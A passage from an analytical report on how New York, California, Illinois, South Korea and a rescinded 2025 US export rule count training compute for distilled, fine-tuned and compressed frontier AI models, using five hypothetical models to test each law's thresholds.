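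The answer could change if Student learned from Teacher's probabilities. If Teacher calculated them during Student's training run, that compute would be part of the run, which would bring the total to $15.7 million and put Student over the floor. If the company ran Teacher beforehand and stored the probabilities, it could argue that the cost was again only $1.7 million. Two identical students could therefore have had different legal status because of when their maker ran the teacher. The European Commission's method of counting has other oddities, but its result doesn't depend on when the teacher was run.

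The student model that the rival trained on bought tokens cost $9 million, so it was over the Act's cost threshold whether or not the cost of generating those tokens was counted. Generating them took about $70,000 of chip time.

### Who would have had duties

The Act's duties fell only on large developers, which the signed text defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The first company qualified by training Teacher. The rival had spent only $9 million, so it did not qualify even if Outside student was a frontier model. Distilled models above the floor counted towards the $100 million, but the rival would have had to train a dozen models like Outside student to exceed that amount.

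The clause therefore mainly affected companies that had already trained a flagship model and then made expensive smaller models from it. If the first company had made Outside student, and it was about as capable as Teacher, the company would have needed a safety protocol for it. A company that only distilled other people's models, and did so cheaply, would have had no duties. While the bill awaited signature, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, noted in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that the distillation clause extended coverage to smaller models but the spending threshold narrowed the set of developers covered.

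| Model | Compute cost at $2 per chip-hour | Frontier model under the text signed in 2025? | Who would have had duties for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | $169 million | Yes | First company |
| Student | $1.7 million, or $15.7 million with Teacher's writing | Probably not | Probably nobody |
| Compressed copy | Almost nothing beyond Teacher's cost | Yes, since it is still Teacher | First company, for copies it releases |
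| Outside fine-tune | $7 million beyond Teacher's cost | Unclear | Not its maker |
| Outside student | $9 million | Only if it was about as capable as Teacher | Nobody |

It is unclear whether Outside fine-tune counts as a frontier model. Its weights took more than 10^26 operations in total, but its "final training run" could mean only the fine-tuning, which cost far less than $100 million. It is not a distilled model, because it is the same size as Teacher. Its maker spent only $7 million, so it had no duties on either reading.

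The New York State Senate's final 2025 text required a developer's protocol to describe how the developer would test whether someone could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. An expensive distilled model was a frontier model, so the first company would have had to consider before release what a rival could build from Teacher's answers.

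Teacher's own protocol might even have had to cover Student. Critical harm included harm that a developer's use of a frontier model had "materially enabled", even if the weapon or crime did not directly involve a frontier model. If Student had learned from Teacher how to make a pathogen and then helped someone make it, Teacher had arguably enabled the harm. Where another person inflicted the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it and the person's conduct was a foreseeable and preventable consequence of those activities.

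A company may not have been able to avoid these duties by keeping its teacher in-house. The act's definition of "deploy" included using a model, with an exception for training or developing "the frontier model" itself. Unlike the exception for evaluation, this one didn't extend to other frontier models, so using an unreleased Teacher to write Student's training data looks like deployment of Teacher.

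### Why the clause disappeared

Hochul began the negotiations by proposing California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back several provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office. They gave up the ban on releasing unsafe models and a test based on compute spending that decided which companies had duties. City & State noted that this test would have covered developers with plenty of investment but little revenue, including Chinese ones.

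The governor gave two main reasons for the rewrite. In her approval message, she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California, a phrase quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Industry had pressed for changes too, according to Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules and give companies clearer expectations.

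None of these reasons is specific to distillation, and City & State doesn't list the clause among the sponsors' losses. It probably disappeared because New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model, which has no such clause. The complaint about specificity could fairly have applied to the phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities", but adding a test might have resolved it without deleting the whole clause.

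The replacement took longer than planned. It passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after its signing, so the distillation clause seems to have been technically in force for eight days.

### The law from January 2027

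The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one. The new definition of a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training by its developer. There is no clause on distillation and no cost test. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same wording, as does Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026), a copy checked on 14 November 2026.

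Student is not a frontier model under this definition. Even if the compute Teacher used to write the training text counted, Student would reach only about a ninth of the threshold, and Outside student about a sixteenth. Either could exceed 10^26 operations only if Teacher's original training also counted, and the definition does not add a teacher's training compute to its student's.

Some law firms' notes still list distillation, mostly because the firms wrote them before the amendments were introduced. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) came out three days after the signing. It described the text as signed and warned that amendments would follow. The law firm Jones Walker tried to describe the amended law before legislators had introduced it, in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), published by National Law Review on 2 January. The firm expected the distillation clause to survive alongside a new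 test of $500 million in annual revenue.

A law with both the revenue test and the distillation clause would have been stronger than anything the legislature passed. A large company that distilled someone else's flagship model would have had duties even if it had never trained a flagship itself or spent $100 million on compute. The enacted amendment has the revenue test but not the clause. Gluck's January 2026 comparison is therefore accurate in calling New York's scope identical to California's apart from an exemption for universities and a required link to New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes the amended scope without mentioning distillation.

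The amendment also removed the 2025 Act's less direct ways of dealing with distilled models. Developers no longer have to describe tests of whether someone could use their model to create another. The "catastrophic risk" they must manage has to arise from an incident in which a *frontier* model does something dangerous, such as giving expert help with a weapon. If Student gave that help, the first company could argue that no frontier model was involved.

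Using Teacher only in-house no longer counts as deploying it. But a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must manage the catastrophic risks of using its models internally and send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months. If Teacher's work on Student's training data created such a risk, the first company might have to consider it in that assessment.

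Distillation could return to New York law. The new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. It probably can't use that power to redefine "frontier model", but it could ask large developers to report which smaller models they have distilled from their flagships. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends. Congress could also intervene. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act bill, notes that the sponsor's summary names the RAISE Act among the state laws the bill would override.

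## Laws that add later training to the total: California's SB 53, Illinois and South Korea

New York took its 2026 definition of a frontier model from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect the following January. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 replaced that bill's separate category for derivatives with a single definition of a frontier model and a rule that adds later training to the model's total. Illinois adopted the same definition and rule in July 2026. South Korea uses the same figure of 10^26 operations but adds two more conditions.

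### What California adds up

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. All five invented models fit that description, so only their training compute determines which are frontier models. The definition has no cost test, so Teacher is a frontier model regardless of what its chips cost to rent.

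The total must include the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer later applies to an existing foundation model. This closes the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos saw in SB 1047. If a developer trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later adds 2×10^25, the total is 1.1×10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model during the later training.

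### Outside fine-tune is a frontier model, but its maker is not a frontier developer

SB 53 places its duties on "frontier developers". A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train it. A company that intends to pass this threshold is therefore covered from the start of the training run.

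Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

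Outside fine-tune totals 1.25×10^26 operations, counting Teacher's original run, so it is a frontier model. But its maker used only 5×10^24, a twentieth of the threshold, and the original run doesn't count toward the maker's own compute. The state could argue that it does, because the developer test refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run. The words "the person has used" make that argument weak. The legislature also stated in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

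To become a frontier developer through its own compute, the company would have to train Teacher on about 33 trillion more tokens. The equivalent figures are 13.3 trillion under the EU's one-third rule and 10 trillion under SB 1047.

Under the two definitions, a frontier model can have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2×10^25, the total is over the threshold, but neither company used more than 10^26 operations itself, so nobody has to report on the model.

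A fine-tuner that is already a frontier developer because of another model must publish a transparency report if it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", even if a different company developed the existing model. A large AI company that built a product on a competitor's published frontier model could therefore have to publish one, while a start-up that wasn't already a frontier developer would not, even if it did the same training.

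Under SB 53, the original developer may still have to consider versions of its model that other people make. SB 1047 explicitly required testing for what others might do with a model, and SB 53 has no such clause. However, it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a developer's deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in an incident involving "a" frontier model. Outside fine-tune is a frontier model. If it gave someone expert help with a pathogen, Teacher's release would arguably have contributed to such an incident, and a large developer should have considered that possibility in its risk assessment. This is an interpretation, but the word "a" supports it because it doesn't limit the incident to the developer's own model, and a company that publishes weights can easily foresee that people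 will fine-tune them.

### Is distillation a modification of the teacher?

Student's status depends on whether distillation is a "material modification" that the first company "applies to a preceding foundation model". If it is, Teacher's original run counts toward Student's total, which is then at least 1.21×10^26 operations. Otherwise, the total is about a hundredth of that.

The better reading is that distillation is a new training run, because it leaves Teacher unchanged. Student started from fresh weights, so its own run is its "original training run". The best counterargument is that "other material modifications" is an open phrase and that Teacher is a "preceding" model in the ordinary sense, since Student follows it in the company's product line. But the statute covers only modifications that the company applies *to* the preceding model, and the company applied nothing to Teacher.

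If the company had instead pruned Teacher to 20 billion parameters and retrained what was left, it would have modified Teacher, and the original run would count toward the total. So two students of the same size and ability could fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one began with some of Teacher's weights. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold would have a reason to start from fresh weights.

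It is less certain whether the computing power Teacher used to generate text counts. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act names synthetic data generation, but California's counting rule does not. The California legislature passed SB 53 after the EU had adopted that recital, so a court might treat the omission as deliberate. But the rule lists what the total "shall include", and courts often treat such lists as incomplete. The basic definition depends on how much computing power someone used to train the model, and generating 10 trillion tokens only to train Student fits that wording fairly well.

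The statute also treats similar work unevenly. It counts the computing for reinforcement learning without separating a model's attempts at problems from the updates to its weights, so the computing Teacher uses to generate text while practising counts towards Teacher's total. The computing it uses to generate text for Student may not count towards any model's total.

The question doesn't matter for Student as described, because its total is far below the threshold either way. But if the company kept only one in ten of the tokens Teacher generated, Teacher would have to generate 100 trillion tokens. That would take 1.0×10^26 operations, and Student's own training would bring the total to just over the threshold. Companies that filter heavily could plausibly reach such figures, so the omission may soon matter in practice.

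SB 53 gives the state little information about a student below the threshold, because it encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models that aren't frontier models. For the teacher, a developer can normally disregard the risk from information the model gives out if the same information is already public from a source other than a foundation model. The first company therefore couldn't excuse Teacher's answers about pathogens by pointing out that Student, or a rival's student, gives the same ones.

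### What makes a version "substantially modified"

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and for each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The basic report covers the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and ways to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

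The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must describe in its framework how it determines when it has modified a model enough to need a new report. Developers could base this decision on additional compute, results on dangerous-capability tests, or the removal of a safeguard, so two developers could treat the same change differently.

This freedom has limits. The company has to publish its test and comply with it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The duty to report comes from the statute, and the framework only describes how the company applies it. If the first company doubled Teacher's compute with reinforcement learning and its framework classed this as a minor update, the attorney general could still argue that the company had "substantially modified" Teacher on any ordinary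 reading of the words. Frontier developers below the $500 million line don't have to write a framework, so they have to interpret the phrase without one.

California is stricter than the EU in one respect, because a large enough change to a model requires a new public report at release, which outsiders can compare with the old one. In the EU, a provider that changes its own model only has to update its existing documents.

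The compressed copy keeps Teacher's training compute total, so it is still a frontier model. The first company can probably sell it without a new report, since compression changes a model's abilities so little. That would change if tests showed that the compressed version refused fewer dangerous requests. An outsider who makes and publishes the copy has used almost no compute and isn't a frontier developer.

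| Model | Total under California's rule (operations) | Frontier model? | Who has duties for it | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | First company | Clear |
| Student | 1.2×10^24, or 1.12×10^25 with Teacher's writing | No | Nobody | Interpretation, but a strong one |
| Compressed copy | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | First company if it releases the copy, otherwise nobody | Status nearly clear; the need for a new report is interpretation |
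| Outside fine-tune | 1.25×10^26 | Yes | Nobody, unless its maker is a frontier developer because of another model | Fairly clear |
| Outside student | 6.3×10^24, or 6.35×10^24 with Teacher's writing | No | Nobody | Clear |

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

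Those criteria make it hard to count a teacher's original training. A company that buys text from a rival can't find out in advance how much compute the rival used, and nobody outside could check the figure. This objection is much weaker when a company distils a student from its own flagship, because it knows all the compute figures from the start.

In its findings, the legislature also concedes that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. This explains why the law leaves out Outside student, but it's a poor explanation for leaving out Student. The first company isn't small, and it already has to write a framework for Teacher, so adding Student would be a modest burden.

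The department must also align with any federal definition, as far as this is consistent with the law's purposes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a federal executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models but left the compute level to the director of the National Security Agency. The order itself therefore gives no number against which to test a distilled model.

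Crowell & Moring also report a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful. Many more flagships would then qualify, but probably few of their students, since Student would need more than 80 times its present training to qualify on its own compute.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois was the third state to pass a frontier AI law of this kind, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its definitions closely follow those of California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses California's counting rule word for word, so the answers for Student, Compressed copy and Outside student are the same as under California's law.

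The result for Outside fine-tune is slightly less certain in Illinois, because the state shortened the definition of a frontier developer. California's definition depends on the compute "the person has used". Illinois's covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model, and those specifications include compute from the original training run. A regulator could argue that the maker of Outside fine-tune trained a frontier model whose total compute meets them.

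The argument probably fails. Accepting it would make anyone who fine-tuned Teacher on a few thousand examples a frontier developer, who would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators clearly copied California's template, and there is no sign that they meant to change its scope so drastically. The question may also matter little in practice for small companies. In the earlier, engrossed version of the Illinois bill, the main civil penalties applied only to large frontier developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

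Illinois also defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. If several companies split a training run to keep each below 10^26 operations, the state could treat them as one developer. SB 1047's sponsors had expected ordinary common law to deal with such splitting. Unrelated companies that build on one another's weights would not be acting in concert, so the law still leaves a gap for models without a frontier developer.

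The main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework and the transparency reports, and must describe any material deviations. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

The audit applies indirectly to some derived versions. The framework has to explain how the company decides that a version is substantially modified, so an auditor can check whether the company followed its own test for Compressed copy or for a heavily retrained Teacher. The auditor could also recommend a better test. The audit is therefore a check on how companies interpret "substantially modified", which California mostly leaves to them.

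It is weaker for Student, because the section places no requirements on a model below the threshold. An auditor might still ask how the company worked out that Student was below it. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which seem to include the compute records for a company's students, since those records determine whether a report is due. But once the auditor accepted the calculation, it would have nothing more to examine and no mandate to test whether Student had learned Teacher's dangerous skills.

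The Illinois Act requires a framework only from January 2028, a year after the state's disclosure filings begin, but sets no such delay for transparency reports. Until then, Illinois has a rule about substantially modified versions but doesn't require companies to explain the phrase, although any company large enough for the rule to matter should already have a framework under California's law.

### South Korea makes the modifier responsible

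South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that its safety duties for the most powerful AI apply only if three conditions hold together:

- cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 operations
- the AI uses state-of-the-art technology
- it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights

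South Korea's government set the compute figure by decree. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that in January the government believed no existing model met the bar. Compute alone doesn't easily explain this, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 operations to train. The other two conditions may be much of the reason.

A draft notice from the Ministry of Science and ICT sets out a more detailed counting rule. Under the draft, all training-related computation counts, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but a company may exclude computation that did not substantially contribute to an actual improvement in performance. The software trade group BSA (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, quoted the draft in comments dated 24 August.

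This wording is broader than California's. Generating a student's training data seems at least as closely related to training as preprocessing it, so the case for counting Teacher's 1.0×10^25 operations is stronger in South Korea. A very literal reading might also count Teacher's original training, which certainly contributed to Student's performance, and bring Student's total to 1.31×10^26 operations. The more natural reading is that the rule covers computation for training the AI in question, not every model that helped. Even on the literal reading, the safety duties would apply to the 20-billion-parameter Student only if it were also state of the art and posed a widespread risk.

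South Korea's draft differs most from the American laws when a second company's training takes a model over the compute threshold. Under the draft, a company whose substantial change makes an AI meet the conditions takes on all of the safety duties. In the earlier example, one company trained a model with 9×10^25 operations and another trained it further with 2×10^25. Neither company is responsible for the resulting model in California, but in South Korea the second company would be responsible for all of it if the model met the other two conditions and the change was substantial.

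BSA objects that a company whose later training pushes a model over the threshold knows the least about how the model was made. It can't inspect the original training data or assess risks that the first developer built in, while the first developer has no duties because its own model was below the threshold. BSA wants the modifier's duties to cover only the risks from its own changes. The objection has some force for documentation but goes too far for testing. Somebody has to test the finished model as a whole, and the modifier is the only company sure to have it.

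The outside fine-tune is different because Teacher's training had already exceeded 10^26 operations before anyone else trained it further. If Teacher already met the other two conditions, the fine-tuning didn't bring it under the law, and this clause of the draft wouldn't apply. The ministry's existing non-binding guidelines are broader. Eichen lists several changes that may make a downstream company responsible, including fine-tuning that alters a system's scope or risk profile, changes to its architecture, and deployment changes that expand its use.

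Another example on that list is "retaining" at least a third of the parameters, which is probably a slip for "retraining". If so, the fraction resembles the EU's one-third test but applies to parameters rather than compute. Outside fine-tune used 4% of Teacher's compute, far below the EU's threshold. But ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so Outside fine-tune would easily meet a test based on the share of parameters retrained, as would a much smaller fine-tune.

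The example about risk profiles also addresses the main objection to the EU's rule, which is that a little training on text about pathogens stays far below the one-third threshold. The Korean guidelines would let the ministry hold the modifier responsible for such training, because it could clearly change Teacher's risk profile. The drawback is that a company can calculate its compute in advance but may not know how the ministry will judge a change in risk. BSA complains that the draft notice doesn't define "substantial change" or "substantial contribution", and that companies routinely fine-tune models.

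South Korea also uses risk to decide when a developer must report on a new version. Under the guidelines that Eichen describes, a developer submits its safety documents within three months of determining whether an AI meets the conditions, and submits more within one month if a modification increases the risk. The first company would have to make a new submission for a compressed Teacher with weakened safeguards, but might not for an extensive, harmless retraining. California's phrase "substantially modified" could cover the retraining but not the compressed Teacher.

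Penalties are small (up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000), and the ministry promised a one-year grace period before imposing fines. The rules may change before fines begin. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group to review the Act. BSA, which takes part in it, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure, whether the duties apply to models or to the systems built on them, and which companies should be responsible for those duties. BSA asked the ministry to hold back the notice until the review ends.

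## The 2025 US export rule on model weights and models built from published ones

The laws of California, Illinois and South Korea count later training toward a model's training total, but none clearly counts the training of the model's teacher. A US export rule did count the teacher's training for some distilled models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

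The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, dealt mostly with chips. It also added the weights of the most advanced AI models to the list of controlled technologies, under entry 4E091. According to the law firm Steptoe, these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

### What the rule controlled

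An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. Entry 4E091 required one for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations if the model was closed, meaning that nobody had published its weights. The requirement applied to every destination, and to anyone who later passed the weights on between or within foreign countries.

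In practice, the outcome depended on the recipient's home country. Companies based in 19 listed places, including the United States, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence. They could also store the weights in most other countries if the site met detailed security rules. For companies based anywhere else, the agency would presume that it should refuse a licence.

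The rule also covered some models that had never been in the United States. The agency reasoned that training on this scale required advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. It therefore claimed authority over any 4E091 model produced abroad with controlled chips, even if the developer later fine-tuned or quantized the model on other hardware.

The agency chose to control weights because a thief or hostile government that obtained them would have the model's full abilities permanently, could remove its safeguards more easily, and could copy the file anywhere. It set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It accepted compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures.

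Unlike the other laws, the rule made the sender of the file responsible, regardless of who had developed the model. The agency needed only a count of the computing operations used to produce the weights, so it didn't have to decide whether a derived model was new.

### Counting the teacher's training

The count included pre-training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not "the collection and curation of the input training data". Read alone, those words would probably leave out the text Teacher wrote for Student. But a technical note to the entry had a separate rule for data that another model generated:

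1. Find the share of the new model's training operations that used unpublished data from a single other model. If it is 10% or less, add nothing.
2. If it is more than 10%, add the operations the other model used to generate the data.
3. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, add the operations used to train that model.

All of Student's training used Teacher's text. If Teacher is closed, Student's total is therefore

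1.2×10^24 + 1.0×10^25 + 1.2×10^26 = 1.31×10^26

This is above the threshold, so the first company would have needed a licence to send Student to a customer based in India, which isn't on the list, and the agency would presumably have refused it. The same model comes to 1.12×10^25 under the European Commission's guidelines, which let developers leave the teacher's training out of the total.

The agency explained most of the weight control at length but gave no reason for this note. The note was probably meant to stop companies from exporting a controlled model's abilities in a smaller file.

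The note also covered some workarounds. It counted different checkpoints and fine-tuned variants of a model as one data-generating model, so the company couldn't have split the writing among 20 versions of Teacher and kept each below 10%. Distilling twice wouldn't have worked either. In the note's example, model A helps to train models B and C, which generate data for model D, and A's training counts only once towards D's total. New York's 2025 distillation clause, by contrast, probably didn't cover a student whose immediate teacher was a distilled model.

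### A cliff at 10%

Only 0.3% of Outside student's training text came from Teacher, so its total was 6.3×10^24 operations and its maker could export it freely. To pass 10%, the rival would have had to buy more than 1.5 trillion tokens of Teacher's text. One token past that threshold, the note would have added about 1.5×10^24 operations for generating the text and 1.2×10^26 for training Teacher, raising the total about twentyfold to 1.28×10^26.

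A rival close to that line would have had trouble applying the rule. It probably wouldn't have known how much compute went into Teacher, and the note had no fallback figure, unlike the Commission's guidelines on modified models. The wording was also unclear for a company that bought 6% of its text from each of two closed models. Neither share passed 10%, but another sentence in the note, on data from "multiple models", could mean that the shares should be added. In that case, only the larger of the two models' training totals would count.

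The percentage is a poor measure of how much a student learns from its teacher, as DeepSeek's success with 800,000 samples suggests. If the first company had trained Student on 9 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on Teacher's best 1 trillion tokens, nothing from Teacher would have counted toward Student's total of 1.2×10^24, even if Student had learned most of Teacher's dangerous skills from those last tokens.

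The company could also have published all 10 trillion tokens. The note applied only to unpublished data, so this would have cut Student's total from 1.31×10^26 to 1.2×10^24. Publication has a similar effect under the EU's guidelines, but it removes only the compute used to generate the tokens.

The export rule was less clear about discarded text than the EU's guidelines, which normally count it. The rule counted the operations used "to generate the data" that went into training, and its exclusion for curation suggests that rejected samples didn't count. This doesn't matter for Student if Teacher is closed, because Teacher's training alone exceeds the threshold.

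The note also made the rule harder to enforce. A cloud company renting out the chips to train Student sees a run of 1.2×10^24 operations, about a hundredth of the threshold. It can't tell that the resulting weights count as having used 1.31×10^26 operations unless it knows where the training data came from. The agency still warned cloud companies to ask about export plans when they helped a customer train a controlled model and the customer or its parent company was based outside the listed countries.

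### Why published weights were free

The rule didn't control weights that a developer had published. The agency knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged that the best published models were weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could do safety research on such models, and small companies could build products outside the leading AI developers' expertise, such as translation software for particular languages.

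A developer could therefore publish Teacher for the whole world but not send it privately to one company in India. This follows from the agency's aim of protecting the lead of closed models, since a published model has no secret left to protect. The agency's judgement depended on published models remaining less capable than closed ones, and it said it would keep monitoring the risks.

The same reasoning applied to closed models that were no better than published ones, because nobody has a reason to steal weights when others at least as good are free. The agency therefore let the 10^26 threshold rise as published models improved. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than "the most efficient 'published' methods" would need to match the most advanced published model's average score on widely used benchmarks. The agency would not lower the threshold when training methods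 became more efficient.

The limit thus depended on the ability of the best published model, not on how much compute its developer had used. Suppose the best published model took 3×10^26 operations to train, but efficient published methods could match it with 2×10^26. The limit would be 2×10^26, and Teacher and Student would both be exempt.

If efficient methods could match the published model with only 8×10^25 operations, the limit would stay at 10^26 and Teacher would need a licence even if it was the weaker model. That contradicts the agency's promise in the preamble to exempt closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The text of the entry does not include that promise for inefficient developers. A strong published model that was cheap to train, like those DeepSeek became known for, might therefore have done little to raise the limit.

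The rule could also treat a distilled model more strictly than its teacher. If the limit were 1.25×10^26 operations, Teacher would be exempt at 1.2×10^26, but Student would still need a licence at 1.31×10^26. This makes no sense as security policy, because Student is 25 times smaller and probably less capable. It happens because the exemption depends on the number of operations, and a student's total always includes its closed teacher's once the 10% rule applies.

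An exporter could classify its own model using the agency's published guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. It could also ask the agency for a ruling.

### Models built from published ones

A company that trains a published model further often keeps the result private. The rule exempted such a model unless the additional training exceeded the higher of two amounts:

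- 2.5×10^25 operations
- 25% of the rising limit for closed models

At a limit of 2×10^26, for example, the ceiling would be 5×10^25. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2×10^25, but the regulation itself gives 2.5×10^25. The regulation normally prevails, and the preamble's figure is probably an error, since 2.5×10^25 is a quarter of 10^26.

Outside fine-tune used 5×10^24 operations, a fifth of the ceiling. If its maker started from a published version of Teacher, the maker could send the fine-tuned model anywhere without a licence under this rule, even though producing its weights took 1.25×10^26 operations in total. To reach the ceiling, the maker would have to train Teacher on about 8.3 trillion more tokens, somewhat fewer than it would take to reach the limits in SB 1047 and the EU's guidelines.

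Going over the ceiling only removed the exemption, so a model still needed a licence only if its total training reached 10^26 operations. If a second company added 2×10^25 operations to a published model trained with 9×10^25, the total would be 1.1×10^26, but the company could export the result without a licence because the addition was below the ceiling. If the first model was closed, the company would need a licence. In California, the same two training runs would produce a frontier model, but neither company would count as a frontier developer.

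The agency justified the exemption by saying that users of open models may need to fine-tune them for beneficial purposes. This reason is sensible for small changes but less convincing near the ceiling, because a training run of 2.5×10^25 operations is very large and could add abilities that no published model has. But a much lower ceiling would have put US companies at a disadvantage against foreign companies that trained the same published model on uncontrolled chips.

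If Outside fine-tune started from a closed Teacher under licence, the exemption wouldn't apply and its maker would need permission to export it. A separate allowance let operators of approved data centres fine-tune a closed, controlled model in an unlisted country if they used no more than 25% of the original's training operations. For Teacher, that limit was 3×10^25 operations, so the work behind Outside fine-tune would have been allowed in those data centres.

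Whether Compressed copy is controlled depends on whether Teacher is closed or published. If Teacher is closed, the compressed version is controlled, because Teacher's weights took 1.2×10^26 operations to train and rounding them doesn't change that. The agency also listed quantization among the changes that left a foreign model under control, and it is very unlikely to have meant to treat American models more leniently. If Teacher is published, the compressed version is exempt, because making it takes almost no additional training.

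The table assumes that the limit is still 10^26 and that the makers of the derived models keep their weights and training data private.

| Model | Operations counted if Teacher is closed | Controlled if Teacher is closed? | Controlled if Teacher is published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | No |
| Student | 1.31×10^26 | Yes | No, its total is 1.12×10^25 |
| Compressed copy | 1.2×10^26 | Yes | No |
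| Outside fine-tune | 1.25×10^26 | Yes | No, the added training is below the ceiling |
| Outside student | 6.3×10^24 | No | No |

Unlike a compressed copy of the same teacher, a distilled model could therefore be exported freely, but only if the teacher supplied just a small share of the training data or the company published that data.

The rule did much less to restrict distillation by foreign companies. The agency placed no new restrictions on access to models through apps and programming interfaces, so a foreign rival could keep buying text generated by Teacher. If the rival trained its student in its own country on controlled chips and passed the 10% line, the student's weights would have come under US export controls. But the rival would have needed a licence only to transfer the weights, so it could have run the model itself without one.

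### The decision to rescind

Objections to the rule were mostly about chips and countries. US allies and AI industry leaders argued that it could weaken competitiveness and undermine innovation, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. The chipmaker Nvidia was among the most prominent critics. The Bureau later adopted much of this criticism, saying in a statement quoted by the research firm Kharon that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". These complaints had little to do with how the rule counted a student model's compute, so its treatment of derived models disappeared from US policy with little debate about its merits.

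The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it planned to rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and that the department planned to publish a formal notice of rescission and later a replacement. A lawyer writing in National Law Review argued that formally rescinding the rule before replacing it would leave no export control on renting chips through the cloud.

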